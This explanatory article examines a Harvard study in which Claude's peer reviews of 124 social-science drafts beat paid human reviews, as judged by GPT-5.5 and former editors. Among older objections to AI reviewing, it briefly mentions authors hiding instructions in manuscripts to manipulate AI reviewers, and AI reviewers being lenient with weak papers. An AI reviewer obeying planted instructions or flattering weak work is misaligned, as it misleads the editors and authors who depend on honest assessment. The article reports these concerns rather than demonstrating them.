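# The Harvard rapidPeer study comparing AI and human peer reviews

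## What peer review is for and what the Harvard study reported

Peer review is the assessment of a research paper by other researchers in its field. Most scholarly journals rely on it to choose which papers to publish and to improve them before publication. In October 2026, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that an AI model now writes better reviews than well-paid human experts, by every measure they could construct. The implications of this finding depend on what a review is for.

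### The two jobs of a review

In the usual journal process, authors submit a manuscript and an editor, often a working academic, looks it over. The editor rejects it at once if it plainly does not fit the journal. Otherwise the editor invites researchers who know the subject to review it, and most journals want more than one reviewer. Some journals hide the authors' names from the reviewers, and reviewers mostly stay anonymous. In a double-blind review, neither side learns who the other is. Each reviewer reads the manuscript, writes a report, and recommends that the editor accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. The editor then decides. If the editor asks for changes, the authors revise the paper and send it back with a written reply to the reviewers. The computational biologist Heng Li (2026) stresses in *Is AI review better than human review?* that authors must answer every comment,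 point by point.

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) defines peer review as two jobs, helping the authors improve the paper and advising the editor on whether to publish it. The jobs overlap, but a review can do one well and the other badly. For example, a reviewer might notice that a survey of 300 people is too small to support a claim about one subgroup. The authors can drop the claim or collect more data, but the editor still has to judge whether the paper would be interesting enough without it. Another report might read, in full, "Sound, but you published two like it last year." That could be enough for the editor to make a decision, but the authors would learn almost nothing from it.

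The second job, advising editors, gives reviewers their power, because they help decide what is published and so influence careers. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues point out in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that publication decisions feed into hiring, promotion and grants.

King and Worthington tested only the first job. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service through which outside experts comment on a draft before its authors send it to a journal. These reviews don't decide whether a paper is published. The service asks reviewers to help the author revise and tells them not to concentrate on whether the paper suits a particular journal. The study therefore didn't test the biggest question an editor faces, which is whether a paper matters enough to publish. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Stephen Turner (2026) takes the result as good evidence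 about improving papers, but he wants an accountable person to keep deciding which ones to publish, because that is "a judgment about what a field should read".

### What is wrong with human review

Complaints about human reviewing are old, and researchers have quantified most of them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues collect many of these figures.

Authors complain most readily about delay. Björk and Solomon compared fields in 2013 and found that a paper typically took 9 to 18 months to go from submission to publication. Editing and production take up some of that time, but finding reviewers is a growing part of it. At five journals published by Elsevier, the share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017.

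Reviewers also disagree with each other a great deal. Researchers usually measure this with a statistic called kappa, which strips out the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that two reviewers always agree, and a kappa of 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. Bornmann and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2010 and found an average kappa of about 0.17 for journal manuscripts. If two reviewers each recommend rejecting half of the papers they read, they would agree on 50 papers in 100 by chance, and on 58 or 59 with a kappa of 0.17. Some of this disagreement is healthy, since a good editor may pick one reviewer for the statistics and another for the subject matter and expect them to notice different things. Still, a paper's outcome depends a good deal on who accepted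 the invitation to review it.

Reviewers also miss errors, which is more worrying for anyone who treats peer review as a safety check. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses of design and analysis in a manuscript and sent it out for review. The average reviewer caught two. Only 10% caught four or more, and 16% caught none. Later experiments with planted errors had similar results. Training reviewers helped slightly, but the gains had faded six months later.

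Nearly all peer review is unpaid. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewers worldwide spent well over 100 million hours on it in 2020. About a tenth of reviewers write about half of all reviews. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing, and that the workload is growing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the large AI conferences, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before.

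Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that human review still has value, but they argue that anyone who proposes to use AI should compare it with reviewing as it actually happens. Paul Bloom, a psychologist who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, made a similar case shortly before the Harvard paper came out. By Turner's account, Bloom wanted to know how AI compares with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. King and Worthington held AI to a higher standard, because rapidPeer pays its reviewers, asks them to read the whole paper and hides the authors' names from them, so several of the usual excuses for a poor review do not apply.

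### Why researchers wanted AI to assist

These AI systems are large language models, computer programs that have learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Their developers then train them further to follow instructions, so they can review a manuscript on request, often within minutes. Because they work by producing plausible text, they can also produce plausible references to articles that nobody wrote. Researchers call this hallucination, and it is the models' best-known fault.

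Until 2026, most researchers who studied AI reviewing concluded that it should support human reviewers, not replace them. King and Worthington give several reasons. Models invented sources and stated errors confidently. They failed to recognise new ideas and were too lenient with weak papers, and their training text biased them towards famous authors and institutions. Authors could manipulate them, for instance by hiding instructions in the manuscript. Uploading an unpublished paper to a company's servers might breach confidentiality. It was also unclear who would be responsible for a mistaken review.

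Hallucination, leniency and blindness to novelty are objections to the quality of the models, and a better model could in principle meet them. In an early test in 2023, Liu and Shah planted mistakes in 13 short computer science papers, and OpenAI's GPT-4 found them in only 7. But Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who cite that experiment, already described GPT-4 as a legacy model, and expected web search and access to databases to reduce invented references. Journals would have to settle confidentiality and accountability by making rules, however good the reviews became, so a comparison of human and AI reviews like the Harvard study can't resolve those objections.

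The advice to keep AI in a supporting role lasted well into 2026. In March, *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), summarised the computer scientist James Zou's view that AI is very good at spotting gaps in a paper but judgment calls still need people. The same month, Turner and two colleagues argued for using AI for quality control while humans continued to judge novelty and feasibility. After reading King and Worthington in October, Turner wrote that this division of labour now looked "maybe a little too conservative" for the part of reviewing that helps authors, but he did not change his mind about the editor's decision.

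### The authors, the paper and the result

King is a University Professor at Harvard, a title the university gives to few of its faculty, and directs its Institute for Quantitative Social Science (IQSS). Worthington is the institute's director of data science. IQSS developed rapidPeer, so the two were testing their own institute's service. They disclosed this as a conflict of interest and added that the findings did not favour the service, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). That is a fair point, since people who run a human reviewing service have no obvious reason to want it to lose. But they do have some reason to think highly of its reviews, and the more highly a reader thinks of those reviews, the more impressive the AI's win becomes. Based on research on earlier models, King and Worthington had expected AI to win only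 in some areas, some of the time.

King posted the working paper on his website on 22 October 2026. The latest version, dated 28 October, has the same main claims. In it, King and Worthington gave a separate section to their robustness checks, the extra tests of whether the result survives other explanations. They also linked to a supplementary appendix that they had only promised in the first version. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Dolan wrote about it on 12 November.

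King and Worthington had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 manuscripts that human experts had already reviewed for rapidPeer. Ten of the manuscripts had two human reviews, which made 134 pairs of one human and one AI review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders. It preferred the same review both times in 132 pairs, and that was always the AI review. Three former journal editors, who did not know that an AI had written one review in each pair, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. A check of individual statements against the manuscripts found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI statements (5.5%) and 152 of 956 assessments of human statements (15.9%). EconoTimes took these counts from the revised paper, and 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first version, gives the same counts, so the revision did not change them.

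The error count addresses the older worries most directly. A judge, whether a model or an editor, may prefer a review because it reads well. But a review is wrong if it complains that a paper has no robustness checks when section 5 reports them.

### What King and Worthington did not measure

King and Worthington say in their introduction that they did not measure two things. One is how much the papers improved after revision. This is a sizeable gap, because improving the paper is the whole purpose of a pre-submission review. An accurate and thorough review can still do little good if the authors ignore it, or if the one comment that matters is ninth in a list of fifteen. To measure the improvement, someone would have to randomly assign authors either the human or the AI review, then have judges compare the revised papers without knowing which review each had received. It would be a little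 surprising if reviews with a third of the error rate did not help authors more, but nobody has run that experiment on these manuscripts.

The other question is what would happen if all reviewing went over to AI. This could go badly even if every AI review were better than the human one it replaced. When a human reviewer has an unreasonable dislike of some method, the author may lose a few months but can try another journal and get another reviewer. If every journal used the same model, and that model were biased against the method, changing journals would not help. EconoTimes reports that the paper discusses this kind of narrowing, along with the influence that a few AI companies would gain. The study compared reviews two at a time, which cannot detect the narrowing because it would come from how much the AI reviews resemble one another.

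They also say that more evidence is needed to know whether the result holds outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. rapidPeer's *About the Journal* limits the service to research on human beings "as whole organisms", which excludes physics and most of biology. Li, whose own field is outside that scope, looked for studies of AI reviewing and found none that tested it in a realistic version of the ordinary journal cycle, where authors must answer every comment. He had already seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing, and he dreads having to reply to a list like that himself.

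## The human reviews and how rapidPeer obtains them

King and Worthington claim that AI beats human reviews "at their best", and that claim depends largely on how good rapidPeer's reviews are. The service takes some care in choosing its reviewers and gives them detailed instructions. But it is small, and most of the praise for its reviews comes from people who use or run it.

### From the Peer Pre-Review Program to rapidPeer

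IQSS launched the service in early 2019 as the Peer Pre-Review Program, partly to save authors time. In *Streamlining the Publication Process with the Magaro Peer Pre-Review Program*, Gottesman and Bernhardt quote Worthington's estimate that a journal takes two months to a year to return its first reviews. A pre-submission review would add about a month and might save the author several rounds of rejection. Worthington also hoped to help junior researchers, who often lack a circle of established colleagues to read their drafts.

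According to an early description of the programme, pasted into a job advert on the freelance marketplace Freelancer, IQSS's faculty affiliates would get both a review by a leading outside scholar and a full replication, in which the institute's staff would redo the paper's empirical analysis. IQSS's later descriptions offer only the review. Replications would have helped the Harvard study by giving King and Worthington an independent record of what was wrong with some of the papers. Social Science One, another programme based at IQSS, announced the same kind of review for the researchers it funded.

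By the spring of 2023 the programme had completed more than 60 reviews for Harvard researchers. That April, Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) became its first outside partner. Salazar (2023), in *IQSS Welcomes WashU into Magaro Peer Pre-Review Consortium*, credits a gift from Alexander and Diviya Magaro with making the programme possible. Notre Dame joined in March 2025 as the third member university. By then IQSS had renamed the service rapidPeer. The Rooney Center (2025), which runs Notre Dame's part of the service, reported that the reviewers came from more than 60 institutions.

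### How a draft gets its review

Faculty and postdocs at the three universities can use the service, as can graduate students preparing a paper for the job market. Recent PhDs can submit work from their dissertations for up to two years. On its *Submissions* page, rapidPeer invites polished papers, rough drafts, single sections, grant proposals, book proposals and pre-registration plans, in which researchers set out, before starting a study, how they will run and analyse it. IQSS's *Eligibility* rules require winners of its research awards to take part.

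The author uploads a PDF with no names on it and gives the authors' names and institutions separately. The author must also propose eight to ten possible reviewers from outside the authors' institutions. The author can also name people who should not see the draft, the kind of journal the paper is meant for, and the sections that need the most attention.

King and Worthington say that experts in the field then pick the reviewer. In 2023 WashU told its faculty that they could suggest names or leave the choice to the programme's associate editors, who include Chase Harrison, a specialist in survey methods, and the economist Gaetano Antinolfi. Suggesting names gives an author some influence over who reads the paper. It also weakens the double-blind rule a little, since an author who has proposed ten people can make a decent guess at who wrote the anonymous report.

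On its *rapidPeer* page, IQSS promises a review within 30 days, and reviews took just under four weeks on average in 2023. The author then revises the paper and sends it to a journal, though some authors return for another review first. Kosuke Imai, a Harvard professor of government and statistics, told Gottesman and Bernhardt that reviewers had sometimes also read his second or later drafts.

### What reviewers do and what they get for it

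IQSS's *Funding* page says reviewers should read the entire paper and make constructive suggestions wherever something useful comes to mind. King and Worthington contrast this with journal reviewers who look for a fatal flaw on page 3 so they can stop reading, or who use the report to discuss their own work. rapidPeer's reviewers should be comprehensive and write at least 1.5 to 2 pages, and they may suggest where to publish. The early description on Freelancer called 1 to 1.5 pages typical, so the service seems to have raised its expectations.

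That description also lists what a reviewer might try to improve:

- the theory, and whether the idea is original and plausible
- the methods
- the paper's weaknesses, and whether the author has admitted and dealt with them
- the way the paper frames its question
- the clarity of the language, notation and argument
- the figures and tables
- the sources of data, theory and literature

King and Worthington later used these same seven review areas to compare the human and AI reviews. Because the list came from the service's own guidance, the human reviewers had a fair chance to address each item. However, a reviewer who covered all seven in two single-spaced pages, or about 1,000 words, would have only about 140 words for each. The early guidance also asked reviewers not to recommend extra work that belonged in the author's next study.

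The best clue to the reviewer's fee is that WashU offered the service to its faculty "at cost", typically $500 per submission. If that covered everything, the reviewer received at most $500. A fee of $500 would be generous, since peer reviewers are usually unpaid. The Unjournal's *How to get involved* page gives a target average of $350 per evaluation, and ResearchHub's *Peer Review Guidelines* set the payment at $150, in the company's own digital currency. Even so, $500 would limit how much effort a professor puts into a review.

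The service also encourages good work by telling reviewers that it will probably bring them another paid review or a chance to submit a paper of their own. IQSS's *Roadmap* for rapidPeer nevertheless lists "Improve reviewer incentives" as a way to ensure good and timely reviews.

### The 134 reviews

The study covers all 124 eligible papers submitted between 2019 and 2026, fewer than 20 a year. King and Worthington describe the submissions as papers, so they presumably left out the grant proposals and pre-registration plans.

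The 124 papers come from a smaller number of authors. Imai had used the service five or six times by early 2023, and Yuhua Wang, another Harvard professor of government, had used it repeatedly. Two papers by one author may have similar strengths and faults, so the sample provides somewhat less evidence than 124 papers by unrelated authors would. The result is so lopsided that this hardly affects the overall verdict, but it matters more for claims about a particular kind of paper.

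Authors had sent these drafts in confidence for a human expert to read, and King and Worthington gave them to commercial AI models. Erz (2026) criticizes the study in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* but credits the pair with asking an ethics board to review it and taking steps to keep the papers out of the AI companies' training data.

A comparison of human and AI reviews would make little sense if the human reviewers had used AI. King and Worthington believe that humans wrote all 134 reviews, "near as we can tell", and give three reasons. Many of the reviews are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Neither the quality nor the style of the reviews changed over time. The reviewers were also paid and answerable for their work.

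The dates are the best evidence that reviewers worked without AI. The programme had completed more than 60 reviews by the spring of 2023, so a large share of the 134 must come from before AI writing was common. The later reviews keep the same style, which suggests that people wrote them too, although a reviewer could have asked a model for a list of problems and then written them up personally. Payment is the weakest evidence, because a reviewer on a fixed fee also gains by finishing quickly. But a few AI-assisted reviews would not explain the gap between the human and AI reviews, because they would make the two groups more alike and so probably narrow it.

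### Were these human reviews "at their best"?

A week after delivering each review, rapidPeer surveyed the author. Of the 74 who answered, 65 (88%) rated the quality of their review as high or very high, according to EconoTimes. Their median score for willingness to recommend the service to other faculty was 10 out of 10.

Many authors did not answer, and the disappointed ones may have been less inclined to. If each answer concerned a different paper, the survey covers about 60% of the 124. Even if every author who didn't answer was unhappy, 65 of 124, or 52%, would still have rated their review highly. The true figure is probably much closer to 88% than to 52%, but the survey isn't enough to determine it exactly.

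High ratings are harder to interpret. Authors know their own papers better than anyone, so they can tell whether a reviewer read to the end, understood the argument and suggested something useful, which many journal reviews fail to do. But authors are less able to notice what a reviewer missed, because an author who is unaware of a major error won't mark the reviewer down for overlooking it. Authors also don't catch every false criticism. Given the error rate in the human reviews, some satisfied authors had probably received reviews containing mistakes.

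Authors may also reward kindness. Li accepts that authors who judge reviews might prefer whichever one requires less work from them, though he thinks a long review that misses the main scientific issue is far worse. *Developmental Reviewing* (2025) distinguishes a constructive review, which concentrates on criticisms and suggestions for the manuscript, from a "developmental" one, which also tries to develop the author. A warm developmental review could earn a high score while changing the paper little. rapidPeer mostly instructs its reviewers to write constructive reviews, but the setting encourages warmth. Stephen Chaudoin of Harvard's government department had the impression that its reviewers "can let themselves be more positive and balanced", and thought the same person would write a different report for a top journal.

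The service also has success stories. Wang was sure that a journal would have rejected one of his papers out of hand without the review. William Nomikos, a political scientist at WashU, revised a paper after two "extremely detailed" reviews, and the journal *World Politics* then invited him to revise and resubmit it. Nobody knows what would have happened to either paper without rapidPeer, and the universities chose these stories to promote the service. Worthington, one of its promoters, called it "the ideal journal model from a researcher perspective" in Gottesman and Bernhardt's article.

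King and Worthington consulted some former editors of major journals, who are better judges of relative quality than authors because they have read many reports. All said that the rapidPeer reviews were among the best they had seen as editors. This is the most useful evidence that the reviews are better than ordinary ones, but it is only a report of informal conversations. The editors did not compare the reviews blind with reviews from elsewhere, whereas three former editors later made a blind comparison with the AI reviews.

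The evidence makes it very likely that these reviews are well above the average that a journal receives, and Turner thinks the design favoured the human side for this reason. King and Worthington say they know of no collection of human reviews "written under better conditions", which is easier to accept than a claim that these are the best reviews humans can write. Better conditions are still imaginable. A reviewer with a week to spare could rerun the analysis, and most journals get two or three reviewers, who can catch what the others miss. For 114 of the 124 papers, the human side of the comparison was a single expert working alone.

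### The mix of papers

Erz reports that critics who went through the study's appendix, including Per Engzell and Lauren Donohue, objected that the papers were almost exclusively quantitative or empirical, with little qualitative work. King and Worthington describe the same papers as covering a wide range of research, including statistical analyses, formal mathematical models and "purely qualitative studies".

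Both descriptions can be true, since a collection can include qualitative studies but very few of them. An institute for quantitative social science probably attracts mostly quantitative work. rapidPeer accepts research with "either a quantitative or qualitative focus", but in its roadmap IQSS aims the service at "disciplines focused on empirical research".

The mix matters because different kinds of papers may require different reviewing skills. Much of what a reviewer can say about a statistical paper can be checked, such as whether the sample is large enough or whether table 3 agrees with the text. A reviewer of an ethnography, a study based on months spent among the people it describes, has to judge whether the author has understood them. AI could be better at the first task than the second.

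The study gives no sign that human reviews did better on qualitative papers. The AI judge never preferred a human review in both orders, so no qualitative paper can have been a clear human win. But the study had only a handful of qualitative papers, too few to settle the question. If there were five, and human reviewers would really win 45% of such comparisons, they would still lose all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five straight AI wins would therefore be compatible with a nearly even contest. There is no such doubt about the AI judge's preference on quantitative papers.

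The result is solid for quantitative social science written by researchers at three well-funded American universities, and suggestive for qualitative social science. Outside the social sciences, it is at most a reason to run the same test. rapidPeer's scope is not entirely clear, because it requires research to concern whole human beings, yet its showcase of successful papers includes one on how the brain's visual cortex represents nearby views. But it does not take papers in chemistry, where a reviewer may have to judge whether a synthesis would work, or in pure mathematics, where a reviewer may have to judge whether a proof is valid.

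## How the AI reviews were written

King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting to write the AI reviews. At higher settings, models like Claude work through a problem in more text before they answer, which takes longer and costs more. An author who pastes a draft into a chatbot on its default settings may therefore get a weaker review than the ones in the study. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic had released a stronger model, Opus 5.5, which Turner used to review the Harvard paper. So the AI's lead has probably grown, and the exact scores and error rates are already out of date.

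Claude wrote each review in an isolated call, with no memory of the other manuscripts or its earlier reviews. It reviewed each manuscript once under each of two conditions, for a total of 248 reviews. For the ten manuscripts that had two human reviews, the same AI review was compared with each.

King and Worthington had no extra AI reviews to choose from. This matters because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If they had generated five reviews of each manuscript and kept the best, they would have compared better-than-usual Claude reviews with ordinary human ones.

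One review per manuscript is enough to compare AI with humans, because random variation between reviews should roughly average out over 124 papers. But it doesn't show how much two of Claude's reviews of the same paper would differ, which an author might want to know. If one review called the sample the main problem and another called it the theory, the author would be in much the same position as someone whose two human reviewers disagree.

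The result does not seem to be specific to Claude. 新智元 reports that in one robustness check, GPT also wrote reviews, and the AI reviews still won more than 90% of their comparisons with human ones.

### The matched and tuned conditions

The two conditions differ in the instructions and the tools that Claude had.

| | Matched condition | Tuned condition |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | Anonymised, with figures and tables | The same |
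| Instructions | rapidPeer's guidelines for human reviewers, word for word | A prompt written for the AI |
| Tools | None | Web search (12.4 searches per review on average) |
| What it can show | Whether AI writes better reviews than humans from the same brief | How well a purpose-built AI reviewer can do |

The matched condition is the better test of AI against humans. IQSS wrote the guidelines (13 of them, by 新智元's count) for people, and the service already asked its reviewers for much the same things in its early years. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone worded the guidelines to suit Claude or the AI judge.

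Claude was given the same brief as the human reviewers, but it had no internet access. A human reviewer could look up a half-remembered article or check how other researchers had measured something, so if anything Claude was at a disadvantage.

Authors can also easily try something similar. Turner recommends giving a current model the manuscript and the target journal's reviewer guidelines, then drafting a reply as if a human had raised the same points. Paul Bloom tried an AI review on a paper he had already sent to a leading cognitive science journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had requested the review before submitting.

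For the tuned condition, King and Worthington wrote a much more demanding set of instructions. According to 新智元, which compares them to the advice of a strict supervisor, Claude had to:

- read the whole text closely, including the figures and tables
- search for earlier research that the author had missed
- cite only work that it had actually found in a search, with a link, and never cite from memory
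- work out which problems the whole paper depended on, and put the two or three most important first
- leave out pleasantries and padding

The instruction about priorities was sensible, because AI reviewers can be very fussy. A Chinese news report, 字母榜's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026), repeats an example from King and Worthington of a model that identifies 2 + 2 = 4 as correct but still criticizes the author for not defining the plus sign. An author who receives a long list of such complaints could easily overlook an important one.

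King and Worthington wrote this prompt before any judging took place and never changed it in response to the judges' scores. They also left out the judging rubric, which contained the instructions for comparing and scoring the reviews. Otherwise they could have reworded the prompt until GPT-5.5 scored the reviews highly, which might not have made the reviews any more useful to authors.

These precautions do not make the prompt completely independent of the judging. Its writers knew which seven review areas mattered to rapidPeer, and telling Claude to look for missing literature was bound to help with sources. This is a minor worry, since the service encouraged its human reviewers to comment on sources too. More importantly, the AI's win did not depend on the tuned prompt, since 字母榜 reports that the AI judge preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs under the matched condition.

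Since the matched reviews had already won every pair, the tuned reviews could only improve on them in particular review areas or in their scores. The clearest improvement was in sources, where the AI's win rate rose from 62% to 100%. Claude got the new prompt and web search together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, but search is the obvious explanation for finding more literature. Human experts know their own fields, and they were fairly competitive on sources when Claude had to work from memory.

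The study's main findings don't all come from the same condition. The claim audit used the matched reviews, as EconoTimes notes. The finding that the AI invented no sources comes from the tuned reviews, in which Claude could search the web and was told to cite only what it found. A model that cites from memory would probably not do as well.

### Supplementary files and hindsight

King and Worthington name two remaining differences between the matched AI reviews and the human ones. The first is that only the human reviewers could consult supplementary files. Social scientists often put extra tests, survey questions or proofs in an appendix, and a reviewer without the appendix may ask for a test that the authors have already run. This difference favours the humans, so it can't explain why they lost.

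If rapidPeer passes on authors' requests for attention to particular sections, its human reviewers also knew what the authors were worried about, while Claude had only the manuscript and the guidelines.

The second difference that King and Worthington name, which could favour the AI, is that Claude's training text may include work that came out after an author submitted a draft to rapidPeer. Suppose an author submitted a draft in 2019 and a journal published the paper in 2021, with an extra analysis that the journal's reviewers had demanded. If Claude's training text included the published version, Claude could recommend that analysis without having worked out that the draft needed it. Even if Claude had not seen the published paper, a 2022 article exposing a flaw in a popular statistical method would help it criticise any earlier draft that used the method. A human reviewer in 2019 could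 not have read that article.

To test for this, King and Worthington split the papers by year of submission. According to 新智元, the matched reviews averaged 8.2 out of 10 on papers from 2022 or earlier, and 8.1 on papers from 2025 and 2026. Journals would have published few of the newest papers in time for Claude to learn from them, and other researchers would have had little time to respond. If hindsight had helped Claude much, its reviews of the older papers should have scored clearly higher. They scored 0.1 higher, about a twentieth of the AI's lead over the human reviews, which averaged about 6.

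The test is fairly convincing. It would be misleading if the older papers were harder to review, because the difficulty could have cancelled out the benefit of hindsight. But King and Worthington saw no change in the quality of the human reviews over time, so the older papers were probably no harder.

Claude may also have seen some of the 2025 and 2026 papers, since social scientists often post early drafts online. That would have helped little, because Claude was given the whole manuscript anyway. Knowing how other people responded to a paper would be useful, but those responses take time to build up. Claude may have benefited from remembering the published versions of a few older papers, but that couldn't explain a win in all 134 pairs.

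The comparison by year is less informative for the tuned reviews, because Claude could also gain hindsight through web search. When it reviewed a draft from 2019, it could find the published paper, or articles that appeared years after the human reviewer had finished. This makes the comparison of sources somewhat unfair for the older papers, since nobody in 2019 could have recommended an article from 2023. But the tuned reviews also won on sources for the newest papers, where Claude had at most an extra year or two of literature. Hindsight probably made some of the wins on sources easier, but it is unlikely to account for all of them.

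Web search could also weaken the anonymity of the manuscripts. A search for related work might bring up the same paper with its authors' names, which could bias the model towards famous researchers. Human reviewers can have the same problem when they look up a paper's topic.

### Ethics review and confidentiality

Most of the authors and reviewers used rapidPeer before anyone could have planned an experiment with Opus 4.8, so an ethics review was appropriate. King and Worthington went to an institutional review board, the kind of committee American universities use to check research involving people. Erz notes that they also discuss possible legal problems with their methods, and is generally content with how they handled research integrity.

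Claude read the manuscripts to review them, and GPT-5.5 later received them too, so the steps to keep them out of training data had to cover both Anthropic and OpenAI. Dolan describes a check in which King and Worthington gave the AI judge the full manuscript along with the two reviews.

Erz does not describe the steps. One likely step is using a business account, since AI companies usually promise not to train their models on what business customers send them. Turner noticed that King and Worthington disclosed using an enterprise AI account, although they did not really explain how they used it.

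Keeping the drafts out of training protects the authors, because a model trained on an unpublished paper might repeat its idea to a rival. It also protects future research, since nobody could fairly test the next version of Claude on these 124 drafts and their human reviews if it had trained on them.

A promise not to train on a manuscript is weaker than full confidentiality, because the text still goes to the company's computers. The tuned condition added a smaller risk, because Claude chose its search terms after reading each unpublished paper. It ran about 1,500 searches, an average of 12.4 per review. A search for earlier work on voter turnout would give nothing away, but one that described a surprising result in the author's own words might reveal what the paper had found. The matched condition avoided this risk because Claude could not search.

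## How the AI judge compared the reviews and what it preferred

King and Worthington used GPT-5.5 instead of Claude to judge the main comparison, because a language model may favour its own writing. GPT-5.5 comes from a different developer, and they had it judge each pair in several ways.

### One pair from start to finish

GPT-5.5, the judge, first read each manuscript without either review and selected which of the seven review areas applied. For a manuscript that presents a mathematical model of how governments bargain and has no figures or tables, it would drop the figures and tables area and keep the other six. King and Worthington fixed this list once for each paper, so the judge could not drop an area after seeing one review do badly in it.

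GPT-5.5 then receives the two reviews. According to 新智元, King and Worthington removed the formatting and any sign of where each review came from beforehand. AI reviews often have headings and bullet points, which could reveal their source and might also bias the judge in their favor.

GPT-5.5 picks the better review overall and in each area on the list, and rates each review from 0 to 10. For the overall choice, it is given only the reviews, so it can't check whether a criticism fits the manuscript. For example, a complaint that a manuscript's bargaining model assumes full information on both sides looks equally good whether or not that is true.

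The ratings are useful because the choices alone can't show how large a difference is. A review that is better every time wins 100% of its comparisons, whether it is slightly better or far better.

### Why each comparison ran in both orders

The order of two texts can influence which one a model prefers. King and Worthington therefore ran every comparison twice, with the reviews in opposite orders, and counted a win only if the model preferred the same review both times. Otherwise, they counted the pair as undecided.

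The first three rows below show how hypothetical judges would choose, on average, across 134 pairs. The last two show GPT-5.5's overall choices, as 字母榜 reports them.

| Judge | AI wins | Human wins | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 33.5 | 33.5 | 67 |
| Always chooses the first review | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Chooses the AI review nine times in ten, in either order | 109 | 1 | 24 |
| GPT-5.5 on the matched reviews | 134 | 0 | 0 |
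| GPT-5.5 on the tuned reviews | 132 | 0 | 2 |

A judge that chooses at random picks the AI review in both orders for a quarter of pairs, picks the human review in both orders for another quarter, and contradicts itself on the remaining half. A judge that always chooses the first review contradicts itself on every pair. Without the two-order rule, that judge would have given the AI a perfect score if the AI review had come first in every pair.

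GPT-5.5 was far more consistent than these imaginary judges. Reversing the order changed its choice in only two of the tuned pairs, so it picked the human review in only two of 268 comparisons. Neither luck nor the order of the reviews can explain that. But the rule does not correct for a preference for AI prose, which would affect both orders equally.

### What GPT-5.5 preferred

EconoTimes noticed that the paper reports the overall result inconsistently. The main text and one table give 132 AI wins in 132 decided pairs, while the main chart appears to show 134 out of 134, with no explanation. The more likely explanation is that the chart shows 100%, for 132 out of 132, above a caption that, as Turner reproduces it, refers to 134 pairs. The chart could instead show the matched reviews, which did win all 134, but this is less likely because it also seems to show the AI winning every comparison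 on sources, where the matched reviews won only 62%. The discrepancy matters little, because the AI won 98.5% of the 134 pairs even when the two undecided ones are counted, and it lost none.

The results for individual areas were almost as one-sided. According to 新智元, the tuned reviews won every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% on figures and tables, and 92% on each of theory, framing and communication. Human reviewers came closest in those last three areas, which depend most on a sense of the whole paper. They won at most 8% of the comparisons in each, and perhaps fewer, since some may have been undecided.

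The tuned reviews averaged 8.7 out of 10 and the human reviews 6.0. The gap was widest on sources (9.55 vs. 4.73), where web search helped Claude, and on figures and tables (7.57 vs. 2.95). Human reviews scored badly on figures partly because many did not mention them.

That last score probably makes the human reviewers look worse than they were. A reviewer who thinks the figures are fine may see no reason to discuss them in a two-page report, and leaving them out does the author little harm. However, the AI also won every comparison on methods and weaknesses, which almost any reviewer will discuss, so its lead can't come only from topics the humans skipped.

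It is hard to know how much a 2.7-point lead would matter to an author. GPT-5.5 gave an average of 6.0 to reviews that most surveyed authors had rated highly, so its scale clearly differs from theirs. The ratings are better evidence of where the AI's lead was large or small than of how much more an author would learn from the AI's reviews.

Erz finds a success rate close to 100% suspicious in itself, because social scientists are usually happy when a factor explains about 30% of the variation in what they study. But a win rate approaches 100% whenever one side's average lead is large compared with how much that lead varies. Suppose the AI's lead averages 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the leads follow a normal distribution, the human review would come out ahead in about 0.35% of pairs, which is less than one pair out of 134 on average. Still, a judge with a strong enough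 bias would also produce a near-perfect score, so Erz is right to want an explanation.

### Does GPT-5.5 just like AI writing?

Turner raises the objection himself, saying, "You'd think that AI likes AI's writing." King and Worthington cite a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, which found that AI models can prefer text written by other AI models. GPT-5.5 comes from a different developer than Claude and wrote none of the reviews in the main comparison, so it can't be favouring its own, but it might still prefer Claude's prose to a professor's.

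Models can also respond to how an answer is presented. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University about AI judges. GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model than GPT-5.5, reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases after the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. Its average reversal rate across five features of presentation was 28.6%. In a separate test, changes in length reversed 36.6% of its judgments.

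A bias of that size would be serious, but too small to produce the Harvard result. If the human and AI reviews were equally good, an unbiased judge would prefer the human one in 67 of the 134 pairs. If presentation reversed 39.4% of those choices, the human reviews would still win about 41 pairs. Even if five separate biases instead each reversed 28.6% of the remaining human wins, about 12 of the 67 would survive. This calculation is crude because biases vary between models and between kinds of text. But GPT-5.5 would have to be much more biased than GPT-4o for the human reviews to win no pairs.

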